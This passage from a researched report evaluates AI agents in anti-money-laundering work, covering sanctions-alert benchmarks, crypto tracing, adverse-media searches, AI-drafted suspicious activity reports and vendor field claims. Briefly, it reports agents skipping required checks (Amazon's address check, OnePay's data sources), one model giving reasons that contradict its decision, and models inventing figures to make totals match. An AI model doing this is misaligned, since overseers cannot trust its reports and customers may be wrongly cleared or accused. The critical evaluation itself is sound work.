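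Huyut traced the misses to a bug in the code that created the small slips. If changing one digit of the day gave an unusable result, the code wrote 18 instead. Someone born on the 31st could end up with a birthday on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict. The bug affected 21 listed people, 20 of whom had an alert. The rule closed all 20 alerts, as the policy required, while the models escalated nearly all of them. These cases had made the rule's miss rate look close to the models'. Without them, the rule missed nobody, and the models' miss rates could plausibly be 2.5 to 3.2 points worse than the rule's, so none of the models passed.

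The models were arguably right about those 20 people, who really were on the list. A bank with badly recorded dates of birth might prefer a reviewer that overlooks a conflicting date when the name fits. But the number of such customers in the test was an accident, so the original comparison doesn't estimate how often this would help a real bank. The corrected comparison has a weakness too, because Huyut removed the faulty cases after seeing the results and didn't generate new ones. The error was noticed only because the test included a rule that should have made no mistakes. L1 AML Bench, whose answers come from human analysts, has no comparable check.

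The models missed people for different reasons. Deepseek mostly treated small date errors as conflicts, although the policy listed them as exceptions. Gemma often classified a reordered or mistyped name as a different name. In 17 of its 24 misses, qwen correctly described the name as a variant and the date as compatible, then closed the alert anyway. Software could catch qwen's contradictions by comparing the stated findings with the decision. It could also compare the dates without error, whereas the models compared them correctly in about 98% of alerts. Huyut suggests using a fixed rule for dates and the model only for names, but did not test this.

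Before any model was involved, the ordinary software had failed to raise an alert on 83 listed people, over three times as many as any model missed. The matching software found every listed person whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. A second search, which compared numerical representations of the names, raised this to 74%. For Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names, it raised the share from 90.5% to 96%. A bank that tests its agent only on existing alerts would not learn about the people its software missed. Looser matching would find more of these spellings, but it would also match more innocent people with similar names, which is one way a screening system can produce unequal error rates.

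About one in ten customers in Huyut's test was on a sanctions list, compared with almost none at a real bank. A real bank would clearly see the drop in false alarms within weeks, but years might pass before a listed person appeared, and missing that one person would be a sanctions breach. The models were also of moderate size, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger ones might do better.

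### Real evidence about the wrong people

An agent can retrieve only true records and still implicate people who had nothing to do with the crime. The clearest example comes from cryptocurrency, where every transfer is on a public ledger, so researchers can check an agent's work one transfer at a time. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 24 real incidents, including the theft from the exchange Bybit. The agent starts with a few known transfers, looks up the activity of the accounts involved, decides which accounts to follow and submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the case. The correct answers come from two earlier studies, which traced the money using public reports and known addresses (the account identifiers on the ledger).

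With GPT-6 Astra, the agent achieved an average precision of 80.82%, and in the median case the figure was 95%.

In the case called ATO, the agent started with a single transfer. It made 292 queries and retrieved 334 transfers, including all 51 that belonged to the case. It then named 333 of the 334 as related to the case, so its recall was 100% but its precision was only 15%. Its precision for addresses was under 1%, because it named about 140 unrelated addresses for each related one.

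Addresses do not correspond one-to-one with people, and the earlier studies may have missed some of the criminals' addresses. But they would have had to miss a great many to change the conclusion. If an exchange used such a list to choose which customers to investigate, most of them would be people whose payments happened to appear near the stolen money.

The agent made the same mistake in the Bitpoint case, where it named 648 transfers and 49 were correct. These two cases account for more than half of the wrongly named transfers in the test. The average precision barely reflects this because it counts each case equally, however many transfers the agent names. The average would therefore be a poor guide to whether to act on the agent's next list.

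In the three largest cases, the agent instead missed almost all the transfers it was looking for. It found less than 2% of them, although over 85% of the transfers it named were correct. In the Bybit case, it named about 2,000 transfers when it should have named nearly 200,000. A short, mostly accurate list can be a good start for an investigator, but a bank that treated it as a complete investigation would miss most of the money.

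Most of the false alarms in a test of adverse-news searches also came from how the agents weighed evidence. *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026) had agents look for press reports and official records linking 47 real businesses to nine kinds of trouble, such as fraud or sanctions violations. Experienced compliance practitioners had labelled the businesses beforehand. Every false alarm cited a source that existed. In 69% of them, the agent had found something real that a practitioner would have set aside because the allegation was unproven, the news was old, or the person involved had only a minor role in the business. Only 1.5% involved the wrong company.

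The low rate of mistaken identity is encouraging, but it may not hold for individual customers, whose names are usually less distinctive than company names. The 69% is a problem for human reviewers. A reviewer who clicks on the links will find that they all work, and may approve the flag without asking whether a ten-year-old allegation should count against anyone. Ahn and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to spend their time checking whether the evidence crosses the bank's threshold rather than whether it is genuine.

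### The same customer on a different day

KYBench is also the most informative of these tests about whether an agent reaches the same conclusion twice. Ahn and colleagues ran three agents three times each on all 47 businesses, with identical inputs. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with consistent verdicts 83.3% of the time, so roughly one business in six could still get a different result from another run. Consistency was 74.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

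One of those businesses was Hess Services, an oilfield company in Kansas. All three runs found the same employment discrimination lawsuit, which the company had settled. One run flagged the company and the other two cleared it, as the human practitioner had. If a bank had run the agent only once, chance would have determined whether Hess Services came under suspicion. Ahn and colleagues argue that senior analysts disagree with each other about as often, which may well be true, but they publish no agreement rate for their own annotators.

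Small changes to the instructions also affected scores. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.1% when told to "Research adverse media for" a business and 87.1% when told to "Identify regulatory and financial crime risks for" it. The score combines precision and recall, with credit for genuine findings that the practitioners had missed. Telling the agent to plan its investigation around hypotheses raised the score by a similar amount. Some of these differences may be noise, since repeating an identical run also changes some verdicts. Still, a bank that rewords its instructions should assume that its earlier test results no longer apply. Banks should also not expect the scores in L1 AML Bench to carry over to their own agents, since their instructions and tools might raise or lower them considerably.

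KYBench comes from Taktile, which sells agents that close low-risk alerts without human review, and the conclusion most useful to Taktile's business has the weakest support. KYBench recommends letting the agent settle the 93% of cases in which it is most confident, and claims that this works as well as having people review every case. The test covered 47 businesses, so people looked at only about three. KYBench also claims that agents produce better evidence than human analysts (14.60 points against 13.50, out of 20), but the scores came from a language model, which may give higher scores to reports written in its own style. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro also conflict. Its combined score is given as 90.3%, but its reported precision of 66.7% and recall of 43.8% would produce about 53% under the published formula. The observations about inconsistency and over-flagging are more believable, partly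 because they don't help sell the product.

The other tests provide less evidence about whether an agent would reach the same result twice. Huyut used settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible and had each alert judged once. Fu and colleagues repeated the Bybit case three times for each of four models, and average precision stayed high, between 87% and 95%. But GPT-6 Astra kept about half of the relevant transfers it saw, while the others kept less than 5%. The results across all 24 cases come from one run each, so it is unknown whether a second attempt at the ATO case would have implicated the same addresses.

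### From a test score to a customer

| Test | Cases | Where the right answer comes from | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 AML Bench (Randall) | 79 alert investigations | Human analysts | A wrong decision or an inadequate record |
| Sanctions alerts (Huyut) | 12,200 synthetic customers | How the customer was created | A missed listed person; an innocent customer escalated |
| AMLBench (Fu and colleagues) | 24 real incidents | Two earlier tracing studies | A transfer or address wrongly named or left out |
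| KYBench (Ahn and colleagues) | 47 real businesses | Compliance practitioners, plus checks of new findings | A risk category wrongly flagged or missed |
| Cove Labs (O'Donoghue) | 110 written scenarios | Experts | A wrong risk rating |

With synthetic customers, the correct answers are known for certain, but the customers vary only in ways the designer thought of or, in Huyut's case, introduced by accident. Real cases are as messy as the ones a bank will see, but their answers are someone's opinion or reconstruction. No test has both real customers and answers known for certain, for the same reason that banks don't know for certain which of their own customers committed financial crimes.

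Even if a test's answer key were perfect, a single score would not predict much about how an agent would perform at a bank. Suppose half the cases in a test need escalating, and two agents each get 65% right. The strict agent correctly escalates 90% of launderers and clears 40% of innocent customers, while the lenient one escalates 40% of launderers and clears 90% of innocent customers. The invented bank with a million customers then uses each agent on its 10,590 alerts, 600 of which concern launderers. The strict agent escalates 540 launderers and 5,994 innocent people, and the lenient one escalates 240 launderers and 999 innocent people. Despite their equal test scores, the strict agent sends six times as many innocent customers to an investigator as the lenient one.

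If the bank then measured accuracy on its own alerts, the lenient agent would score about twice as high, because most of the alerts are false and it closes most of them. It would also miss 60% of the launderers. To predict what happens to customers, the bank needs the two error rates separately, measured on alerts like its own. Huyut's study reports both, though for an artificial population. The bank can't calculate either rate from a combined score such as the 43% on L1 AML Bench.

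The types of failure in these tests probably carry over to banks better than the failure rates do. L1 AML Bench and AMLBench use different data and tasks, but agents did badly on the largest cases in both. A bank could reasonably expect an agent to have trouble with a customer who has hundreds of counterparties, even if the bank can't predict how much.

In a test that uses analysts' decisions as the answer key, an agent with a perfect score would still leave some innocent customers under suspicion, because it would repeat the analysts' mistakes. If the grocer's case were in the test, the agent would have to escalate it to be marked correct.

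## Tests of written reasons and draft reports

An agent can be right to report a customer and still write false things about them. Scores for decisions are a poor measure of such errors. Randall describes a record standard in L1 AML Bench under which either a false statement or a thin explanation can cause an agent to fail a case.

### What a report has to contain

American, British and Australian authorities ask for much the same content. The narrative should cover who did what, when, where and how, and explain why the bank finds the activity suspicious. The FFIEC also asks for individual dates and amounts where possible, and a comparison with what similar customers normally do. The National Crime Agency's *UKFIU SARs Best Practice Guidance* (2025) allows 8,000 characters for the reason for suspicion and asks firms to describe the suspected criminal property. AUSTRAC, Australia's financial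 intelligence unit, advises firms in *Suspicious Matter Reporting* (2025) to name the likely crime even if they aren't sure.

None of these lists of contents specifically mentions facts in the customer's favour. A drafter could follow them closely, describe the grocer's four deposits in detail and still leave out her payment to the fair's organisers.

AUSTRAC's sample reports mostly express suspicions tentatively, for example that a customer "may be involved in money laundering". But one recommended sample mentions "20 structured cash deposits", and the same guide defines structuring as deliberately dividing cash to avoid the reporting threshold. The sample therefore states the customer's intention as fact. A model that imitates such samples will probably also state intentions as facts.

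The wording matters because British reports can't have attachments, so an investigator has to rely on the text or ask the bank for more information. Most reports stay on a searchable database for six years. AAT Comment's *SARs Reporter Booklet highlights* cites the National Crime Agency as saying that reports that prompt no immediate action often become valuable later, when linked with other intelligence. A false statement in a report could also be linked with other intelligence later.

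An error in a filed report is also hard to correct. The customer can't read the report, and a British bank can't view it again after sending it. If new information strengthens the suspicion, the bank should file another report, but the National Crime Agency tells firms not to file one if the information weakens or removes the suspicion. Requests for consent to a payment follow a different process. If a grocer produced a stall permit that explained the suspicious activity a month later, the original accusation would stay on the database, with no later report to record the new evidence.

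American banks can at least ask the grocer to explain her cash first. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) describes a joint statement that FinCEN and four other agencies issued in September 2026. According to Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)*, the statement clarifies that the secrecy rules don't stop a bank from discussing the underlying facts of a suspicious transaction with the customer. The grocer still couldn't find out whether the bank had reported her or what it had written.

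### How drafts go wrong

The grocer's case can illustrate six kinds of error.

| Error | What the draft might do | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum or date | "She deposited $36,200 in two weeks." | Recalculate from the ledger, which shows $35,200 in three weeks |
| Invented fact | "She told branch staff she could not explain the cash." | Search the file for the conversation |
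| Policy that does not exist | "Policy 7.3 requires a report after three deposits above $7,000." | Look up the policy |
| Innocent explanation left out | It omits her payment to the fair's organisers | Compare the draft with everything the agent retrieved |
| Suspicion worded as fact | "She split her deposits to avoid the cash report." | Ask what evidence shows her intention |
| Reason that did not drive the decision | It cites the deposits, but an old alert alone would have led to the same recommendation | Remove the deposits from the file and run the agent again |

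A reviewer who checks every figure in a draft against the ledger can still miss other errors. In particular, a draft can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) sorts errors in AI summaries of financial texts into ten types, including facts attached to the wrong party, invented causes and lost qualifiers. But these types cover only claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support, so they don't include the omission of an explanation.

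Models sometimes invent a fact to fill a gap. *LAVA* (2026), a paper on auditing financial documents, describes a document that gave an end date but no start date. The model used the payment date as the start date and marked it as present in the document. In another example, the model made up a number to make the arithmetic match the stated total, so adding up the figures would not reveal the error. This kind of error may be likely in SARs, because the guidance asks for many details and the file often lacks some of them.

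Models also make mistakes when they cite the law, an error much like inventing a bank policy. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their answers. OpenAI's o3 got 30.8% of these mentions wrong when given example answers, and 22.8% when also given the text of the law. Newer models may do better, but a bank's internal policy is rarely public, so a model has to guess any part that the bank doesn't supply.

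Nobody seems to have published a count of the false statements in AI-drafted SARs that banks have filed. Such a count is difficult because outside researchers can't see the reports. Naik and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 raw case data and asked for drafts. The models did reasonably well on simple cases, but in complicated ones they invented interactions and transactions even when told not to add information, and correcting the drafts used up the time saved. The researchers mention that such errors often exceed 20–30% of generated content, but they took this figure from a general paper on language models, not from their own drafts. The models they tested are also several generations old.

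### Making a model show its evidence

The closest thing to an error count is for the reasons that models give when they triage alerts. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu built a system that collects evidence about an alert: bank policies, the customer's profile, the rule that raised the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. Each item has an identifier. The model then decides whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert, and cites identifiers in every paragraph of its reasons. It lists contrary and missing evidence separately. Software checks that the identifiers exist and that amounts and dates match the evidence, and sends faulty drafts back for rewriting.

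A counterfactual check then tests whether the stated reason affected the decision. The model proposes a small, plausible change to the case that should alter the decision. A set of rules or a separate scoring model confirms this, and the agent runs again on the changed case. Suppose the agent's stated reason for escalating the grocer's alert is that she deposited far more cash than expected. If her profile listed expected cash deposits of $12,000 a week instead of $3,000, that reason would no longer apply. If the agent still escalated the alert and gave the same explanation, it probably had some other reason. The system can also delete a piece of evidence to see whether the explanation stops relying on it.

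The researchers compared this system with simpler methods, including a graph model, which looks for suspicious patterns in the network of payments between accounts. They scored decisions to escalate by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers also scored the written reasons on three measures. Citation validity is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the evidence. Evidence support is the share of sentences whose names, amounts and other details appear in the evidence they cite. For counterfactual faithfulness, the researchers removed an important piece of cited evidence and measured how often the model stopped citing it and changed its reasons or decision as expected.

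| Method | F1 | Citation validity | Evidence support | Counterfactual faithfulness | Wrong numbers | Invented policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.29 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Graph model | 0.56 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| With evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

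The full system's precision was 0.53, so nearly half of the alerts it escalated were false. Its lead over the graph model is modest, and retrieval accounts for most of its improvement over the language model alone. The comparison with the language model alone is a little unfair, though, because that model received only an alert summary and some transactions, so it had little to cite.

Citation validity is also a weak test, since a citation can exist and be irrelevant. Evidence support is a stricter one, and the score of 0.88 means that about one sentence in eight mentions something its source doesn't contain. Even a supported sentence can be false. "She deposited $9,500 to avoid the cash report" would probably pass if the cited ledger showed a deposit of $9,500, although the ledger wouldn't show her motive.

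The 3% rate of wrong numbers is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether it is a share of figures, sentences or alerts. If it is a share of alerts, 97% of the written reasons have no such error. If it is a share of figures, a long narrative with 20 figures has about a 46% chance of containing at least one wrong number, assuming errors are independent.

A faithfulness of 0.76 means that the model failed to adjust properly in about a quarter of the tests. Some of those failures may be harmless, since other evidence can justify the same decision. Passing the test also doesn't make a decision right. For example, an agent could escalate the grocer's alert because of her deposits, give exactly that reason and still be wrong about her.

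All these figures come from synthetic data. The main dataset has 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, generated by a statistical model of a real bank's records, and a simulator produced further payment networks with known laundering patterns. Synthetic records don't include innocent explanations such as a stall at a summer fair, so these results reveal little about whether the system would leave one out. The researchers describe a test with conflicting or incomplete evidence, which would come closer to the grocer's case, but report no result. They also don't name the language models, and no investigator reviewed the reasons.

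*Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) ties the text more directly to the decision by allowing a draft SAR to describe a transaction or relationship as suspicious only if its measured contribution to the fraud model's score is large enough. This should prevent reasons unrelated to the score, but it can't add an innocent explanation that the fraud model doesn't account for.

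### A system that drafts whole reports

Naik and colleagues developed Co-Investigator AI to address the failures of plain prompting. It divides the work among several agents. Software organises the case data and masks personal details before the data reaches an outside language model. Statistical models identify possible types of crime, and a planning agent activates specialist agents. For example, one looks for unusual payment volumes and another for links to high-risk countries. A further agent searches news and sanctions lists. A drafting agent then combines the findings into a report, a checking agent reviews the draft, and a human investigator edits it.

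The checking agent compares the draft's amounts, dates, countries and identities with the original data, which should catch many wrong sums. It also compares the draft with the specialists' findings and flags differences and omissions. That comparison only works if the specialists are right. If one of them wrongly calls the grocer's summer cash abnormal, the checker will confirm that the draft says so. The specialists all look for signs of risk and none looks for innocent explanations, so the checker is more likely to notice when the draft omits a sign of risk than when it omits an innocent explanation.

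Before using the system on live cases, the researchers compared its drafts with narratives written by investigators. They used fixed rules to check details such as dates and amounts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess how similar the drafts were in meaning to the investigators' narratives. They describe the scores as consistently high but don't publish them.

Six investigators from a fintech company also rated the drafts from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues divided these averages by five and concluded that the drafts were 70% complete and saved investigators around 61% of their time. But the ratings are opinions, and the paper reports no timings. Dividing by five would turn even the lowest possible rating into a 20% time saving, and 3.06 is almost exactly the middle of the scale. The paper doesn't report how many drafts the investigators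 rated, how human-written reports would have scored or how many drafts contained a false statement. The ratings suggest that investigators found the drafts a usable starting point, but not that the drafts were accurate.

### Checking one model with another

Both the checking agent and the Gemini scores depend on one model detecting another's mistakes. Three of the same researchers, Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang (2026), later warned in *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* that a model acting as a judge may favour an answer because of its position or length, or because a related model wrote it. Its standards can also drift when the task or policy changes. They recommend fixed checks first, then scores from several models, with a person reviewing cases where the models disagree or have low confidence. They also recommend comparing each model's judgements with those of human experts before relying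 on that model, but they publish no figures on how well the two agree.

Having the same model check a draft twice may help less than it seems to. *From Tokens to Semantics* uses GPT-4.1 to judge each summary twice and counts an error if either judgement finds one. Suppose a single judgement catches 80% of faulty drafts and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If two judgements made their mistakes independently, they would miss only 4% of faulty drafts, though they would wrongly flag 19% of sound ones. But two runs of the same model probably overlook many of the same errors, and if they always missed the same drafts, they would still miss 20% of the faulty ones.

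A different model might have different blind spots, but it would still read the same file. If the file doesn't mention the fair, no checker can add it to the draft. A checker could help most by pointing out that nobody has asked the grocer about the cash.

Checkers may also do better with specific instructions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who assessed AI answers to scholarly questions rarely noticed invented citations at first, and one expert noticed one only because their own name was wrong. When the researchers gave them a list of error types, invented material was among the errors they identified most often. This suggests asking human or AI checkers to look for each kind of error separately instead of asking them whether the draft is good.

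### Whether fluent reports are better reports

Human-written reports are often poor, so agents have room to improve them. The FFIEC complains of incomplete, incorrect and disorganised narratives. Rimon, Shabana and Seelig (2024) note in *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* that examiners fault firms for leaving out basic facts or connected people and for filing late. They expect AI to help firms write concise, complete narratives and find links between separate cases, although the firm remains responsible for what it files. Nie and colleagues also argue that AI drafts make reports more consistent with regulators' expectations.

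Language models could probably improve the presentation of reports. One of AUSTRAC's examples of a bad report is a paragraph in capital letters, full of internal abbreviations, which a model could easily make readable. But the same skill could do harm. Another bad example describes an account that received money by bank transfer and 50 cheques for $250, and was then closed and paid out. AUSTRAC objects that the report names no warning signs and doesn't identify who sent or received the money. A model could turn those few facts into several orderly paragraphs about the rapid movement of funds without finding any of the missing names, which would make the report's weakness harder to see.

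Researchers could test how serious this is by giving investigators strong and weak cases, some written up by people and others by an agent, and asking which cases deserve attention. If investigators had more trouble telling strong cases from weak ones in the agent's versions, the fluent writing would be hiding useful information. None of the studies of AI drafting described here included such a test.

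The other worry is the volume of reports. Thomson Reuters expects agents to add more noise than useful intelligence, and at least one financial intelligence unit shares the concern. According to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*, Katie Miller, AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, doesn't want banks to flood the agency with "low-quality" machine-written reports full of data but of little intelligence value. Industry sources also said that officials had urged several banks to use AI more carefully and had privately reprimanded a major one. Miller's own comments were milder. She said that banks were leaning towards fewer, better reports, and that AUSTRAC would need to look into it if they used AI just to file more.

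## What banks and vendors report from use

Companies that use agents mostly publish how much time the agents save. Some also report how many alerts no longer reach a person. Hardly any report how many of the agents' decisions later proved right, although that figure matters most to customers.

### Time saved

First National Bank of Omaha says its agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts, Crosman reported in June 2026. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by the supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, reports the same 50% reduction, but only for sanctions alerts and reviews of higher-risk customers. The bank has a second AI tool for fraud cases. Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation* reports that this tool saves 11 to 13 minutes per case, or 35–40%, which implies that a case used to take about half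 an hour.

The payment company Stripe reports a smaller time saving. *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* (Phillippi and Cui, 2026) describes agents that research individual questions in a compliance review while a person answers each one. The median review took 26% less time. This result may be as good as the Omaha bank's, because it covers the whole review and not only the research. Stripe's analysts had spent up to 80% of their time gathering documents, so halving that part alone would shorten a review by up to 40%.

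Stripe's reviewers also gave the agents helpfulness ratings of over 96%. These ratings don't establish that the agents' work was correct, because a reviewer may like a clear summary without learning that the agent overlooked a record. Stripe tests each agent against human quality standards before reviewers see its work, but Phillippi and Cui publish no error rate from those tests.

The largest totals come from Payward, which owns the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken. Bretton's agents have reviewed over 21,000 cases there and saved more than 52,000 hours, according to Bretton AI's *Payward, parent company of Kraken, saves 52,000 hours of manual compliance work*. Most of this work is checking the documents and owners of corporate customers, not deciding alerts. The total hours saved appears to be 21,000 cases multiplied by a claimed saving of 2.5 hours per case, which gives 52,500, rather than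 a separate measurement.

At Payward's current rate of about 2,000 cases a month, 21,000 cases would take ten or eleven months. Roughly 30 full-time people would work 52,000 hours in that time, yet Payward cut its contractors from about 300 to 200. Either the contractors worked short hours or much of the cut had another cause. One analyst monitors the quality of the agents' output full time and would have about five minutes per case if they reviewed every one.

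### Alerts that no longer reach a person

Bretton's other customer stories deal more directly with decisions that affect people. Bretton AI reports that Meso, which converts ordinary money into cryptocurrency and back, had "a 95% decrease in false positives handled by humans". Further down the same page, this becomes a "95% decrease in false positives", which is a different claim. The first requires only that the agent close alerts before a person sees them, and would hold even if some of those alerts concerned money launderers.

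Bretton AI claims in *Fluz automates AML alert handling and raises the bar on compliance* that a cashback company saw a 98% reduction within two weeks. That is far too short a time to find out which of the closed alerts the agent should have escalated.

At an unnamed fintech company, escalations from the first review to senior analysts fell by about 95%, according to Bretton AI. This could be excellent or alarming. At the invented bank with a million customers, the first reviewer escalated 1,539 alerts, and a 95% cut would leave 77. Since 600 of the bank's alerts concern launderers, even an agent that escalated only launderers would miss at least 523 of them. But the fintech's cut could be almost entirely beneficial if its staff used to escalate nearly everything out of caution, or if launderers are much rarer among its alerts. Someone has to investigate a sample of the closed alerts to find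 out.

*The Bretton Ledger*, Bretton AI's list of product changes, warns that every alert cleared when it should have reached an analyst adds risk. It announces an update to sanctions and watchlist screening with "fewer alerts that need escalation cleared automatically". So the earlier version cleared some alerts that it should have escalated, and the new one presumably still does. The list doesn't report how many alerts either version wrongly cleared.

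Coinbase, another cryptocurrency exchange, has published figures closer to what customers experience. In 2025 it said account lockouts had fallen by about 82% within a few months, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase says it’s reduced account lockouts by 82%*. The company credited better-tuned statistical models, not agents. Its chief executive later claimed that AI had made resolving account restrictions 90% faster, with people validating every outcome, according to crypto.news' *Brian Armstrong says Coinbase AI cut restriction delays by 90*. Both changes help innocent customers, but neither figure shows whether Coinbase restricted the right accounts.

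### Agreement with old decisions

Amazon is one of the few users to publish accuracy figures. In November 2025 it described agents that investigate possible matches between its customers and sanctions lists after simpler software has removed the weakest matches. The agents decide more than 60% of the volume automatically. Amazon reports 96% accuracy, 96% precision and 100% recall "for historical decisions", and says the agents outperform humans.

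If Amazon's own investigators made those historical decisions, the test mostly measured how often the agents agreed with them. It couldn't show that the agents did better than the investigators, because it counted the investigators' answers as correct. Amazon's claim that the agents outperform humans would have to rest on some other comparison, which Amazon doesn't describe.

If all three figures also describe the same cases, at least two thirds of those cases must have had the answer that Amazon counts as positive. On a test where 96 of 100 cases had that answer, an agent that gave it every time, without investigating anything, would have 100% recall, 96% accuracy and 96% precision. Because the figures are rounded, Amazon's agents could be better than that. Nearly all their errors were innocent customers whom they flagged, if "positive" means a real sanctions match, or listed people whom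 they cleared, if it means a false alarm.

Amazon may have used separate samples or averaged the figures in a way that explains the apparent discrepancy. As published, the figures are not good evidence that the agents are safe to run unsupervised. Amazon's account of an early failure is more informative. The agents sometimes skipped the address check because the names seemed too different for the address to matter, much as OnePay's agent skipped data sources. Amazon now uses software to enforce the order of some steps.

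### A month of money-mule alerts

The most detailed results from use come from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. The system isn't an agent. A statistical model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week using 280 measures, such as how much money enters an account compared with how much leaves. Another program works out which ten measures most affected a customer's score, and a language model turns them into a short narrative. Three full-time analysts read the narrative with the alert and decide whether the customer is a mule.

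The bank ran the system for one month and compared it with its old fixed rules. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| | Old rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alarms | about 82 | about 33 |

OCBC's analysts confirmed twice as many money mules, and false alarms fell by more than half even though the system raised more alerts. OCBC had replaced its rules with a better way of choosing customers, so fewer innocent customers came under investigation. The opposite happened when the invented bank loosened its rules.

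The paper's counts don't quite agree. Zhang and colleagues write elsewhere that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week for four weeks, which would be 400 cases, not 302. That would mean 44 false alarms, still about half the old number. They also report a 60% gain in detection "beyond existing review workflows", whereas the table implies a doubling. Perhaps the 60% excludes mules whom other teams would have found anyway.

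A more serious problem is that the analysts who judged the new alerts had read the system's case against each customer. The language model has instructions to look for suspicious patterns that explain the score, but none to look for innocent explanations. Analysts said these narratives pointed them to "specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor". This may have helped them recognise real mules, but it also means the system influenced the standard by which the analysts judged it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the narratives may sway analysts.

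If this influence explained the whole drop in false alarms, the analysts must have wrongly confirmed about 49 innocent customers, nearly one in five of the 269. That seems a lot for three experienced people, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. OCBC could measure the effect by hiding the narrative for a random half of the alerts. Wrong confirmations would also harm later versions of the model, because the bank adds confirmed cases to its retraining data.

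The narratives contain errors. Independent evaluators rated three language models on 20 alerts, and the one that OCBC chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Common mistakes across the three models included exaggerating how much a measure had affected the alert's score, occasionally by a factor of ten. One published example describes a customer as an entity that "has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and cites a suspected attempt to misuse established accounts. The 32 years may well be the customer's age, since the detection model's most influential measure is the number of days since birth. The analyst confirmed that alert. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the evaluation doesn't show how persuasive a narrative about an innocent customer would be.

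The 89% figure also doesn't measure how many mules the system missed. In a test on cases that people had already reviewed, about one in five known mules scored below the alert threshold, which OCBC had set partly to match the number of cases its analysts could handle. The test didn't include mules nobody had reviewed.

### Failures that stay hidden

Starling Bank, a British online bank, did not notice until January 2023 that its automated screening had compared customers with only a fraction of the British sanctions list since 2017. During those years it grew from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. An internal review then found wider weaknesses in its sanctions controls. In 2024 the UK Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling £29 million, partly because of the screening fault. The fine also covered thousands of accounts that Starling had opened for high-risk customers after agreeing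 not to.

Starling's failure did not involve an AI agent, but it would have been just as hard to detect with one. The missing names raised no alerts, so an agent reviewing the software's alerts could have decided every one correctly and still let listed people through. Starling could have found the fault much earlier by entering names from across the list and counting how many raised an alert.

The accounts from Stripe, Amazon, OCBC and Payward mention no penalty or lawsuit over an agent's decision, but that is weak evidence that agents have done no harm. Because the reports are secret, customers can't complain that an agent got one wrong. American supervisors also keep most of their criticism of individual banks confidential, and a major Australian bank reportedly received its reprimand over its use of AI in private. Public penalties also come late. Starling was fined seven years after its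 fault began, and banks have used agents for this work only since about 2025.

### Why the field figures look better than the tests

Bretton's customers describe its agents as accurate and thorough. That can be true even though, as Randall reported, the best model in Bretton's own benchmark passed only 43% of cases.

For one thing, the cases are easier. Bretton AI (2026) recommends its agents for routine first reviews and leaves complex investigations to people, who get a different tool. OCBC's model scores many thousands of customers each week, but analysts see only the 100 or so that it flags with the most confidence. Even OCBC's old rules were right 61% of the time, while people in the industry usually quote about 5% for AML alerts. A bank with ordinary transaction monitoring shouldn't expect a figure close to 89%.

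Vendors also choose which customers to write about, and a company whose agent failed is unlikely to volunteer for a case study. The companies that appear have praised the product in public and would find it awkward to publish a high error rate later.

Users also measure different things from the benchmark. A model in the benchmark failed if its record of the investigation was inadequate, but an agent that writes an inadequate record still saves time. When users measure accuracy, they may count agreement with past human decisions, as Amazon seems to have done. Almost nobody reports checking closed alerts for suspicious activity the agent missed. An agent that closes too many alerts will therefore look better than a careful one on most of these measures, because it saves more time and sends fewer alerts to people.

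Vendors can reasonably reply that a general benchmark tests a model on unfamiliar cases, while a bank buys an agent that the vendor has fitted to the bank's policies and data. Bretton describes its agents as "layered over your data and policies". Meso explained how it wanted alerts reviewed and gave feedback on a test batch before it started. At Payward, Bretton spent two to three weeks validating the agents on live data and mapping the requirements of seven companies. This work probably helps a good deal, since KYBench and OnePay's experience both suggest that agents' performance depends heavily on how their instructions are worded.

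Fitting an agent to a bank's policy mainly makes it do what the bank already does. If the policy treats any unexplained cash as suspicious, a well-fitted agent will escalate a grocer who deposits unexplained cash every summer, and the bank will count each escalation as a success.

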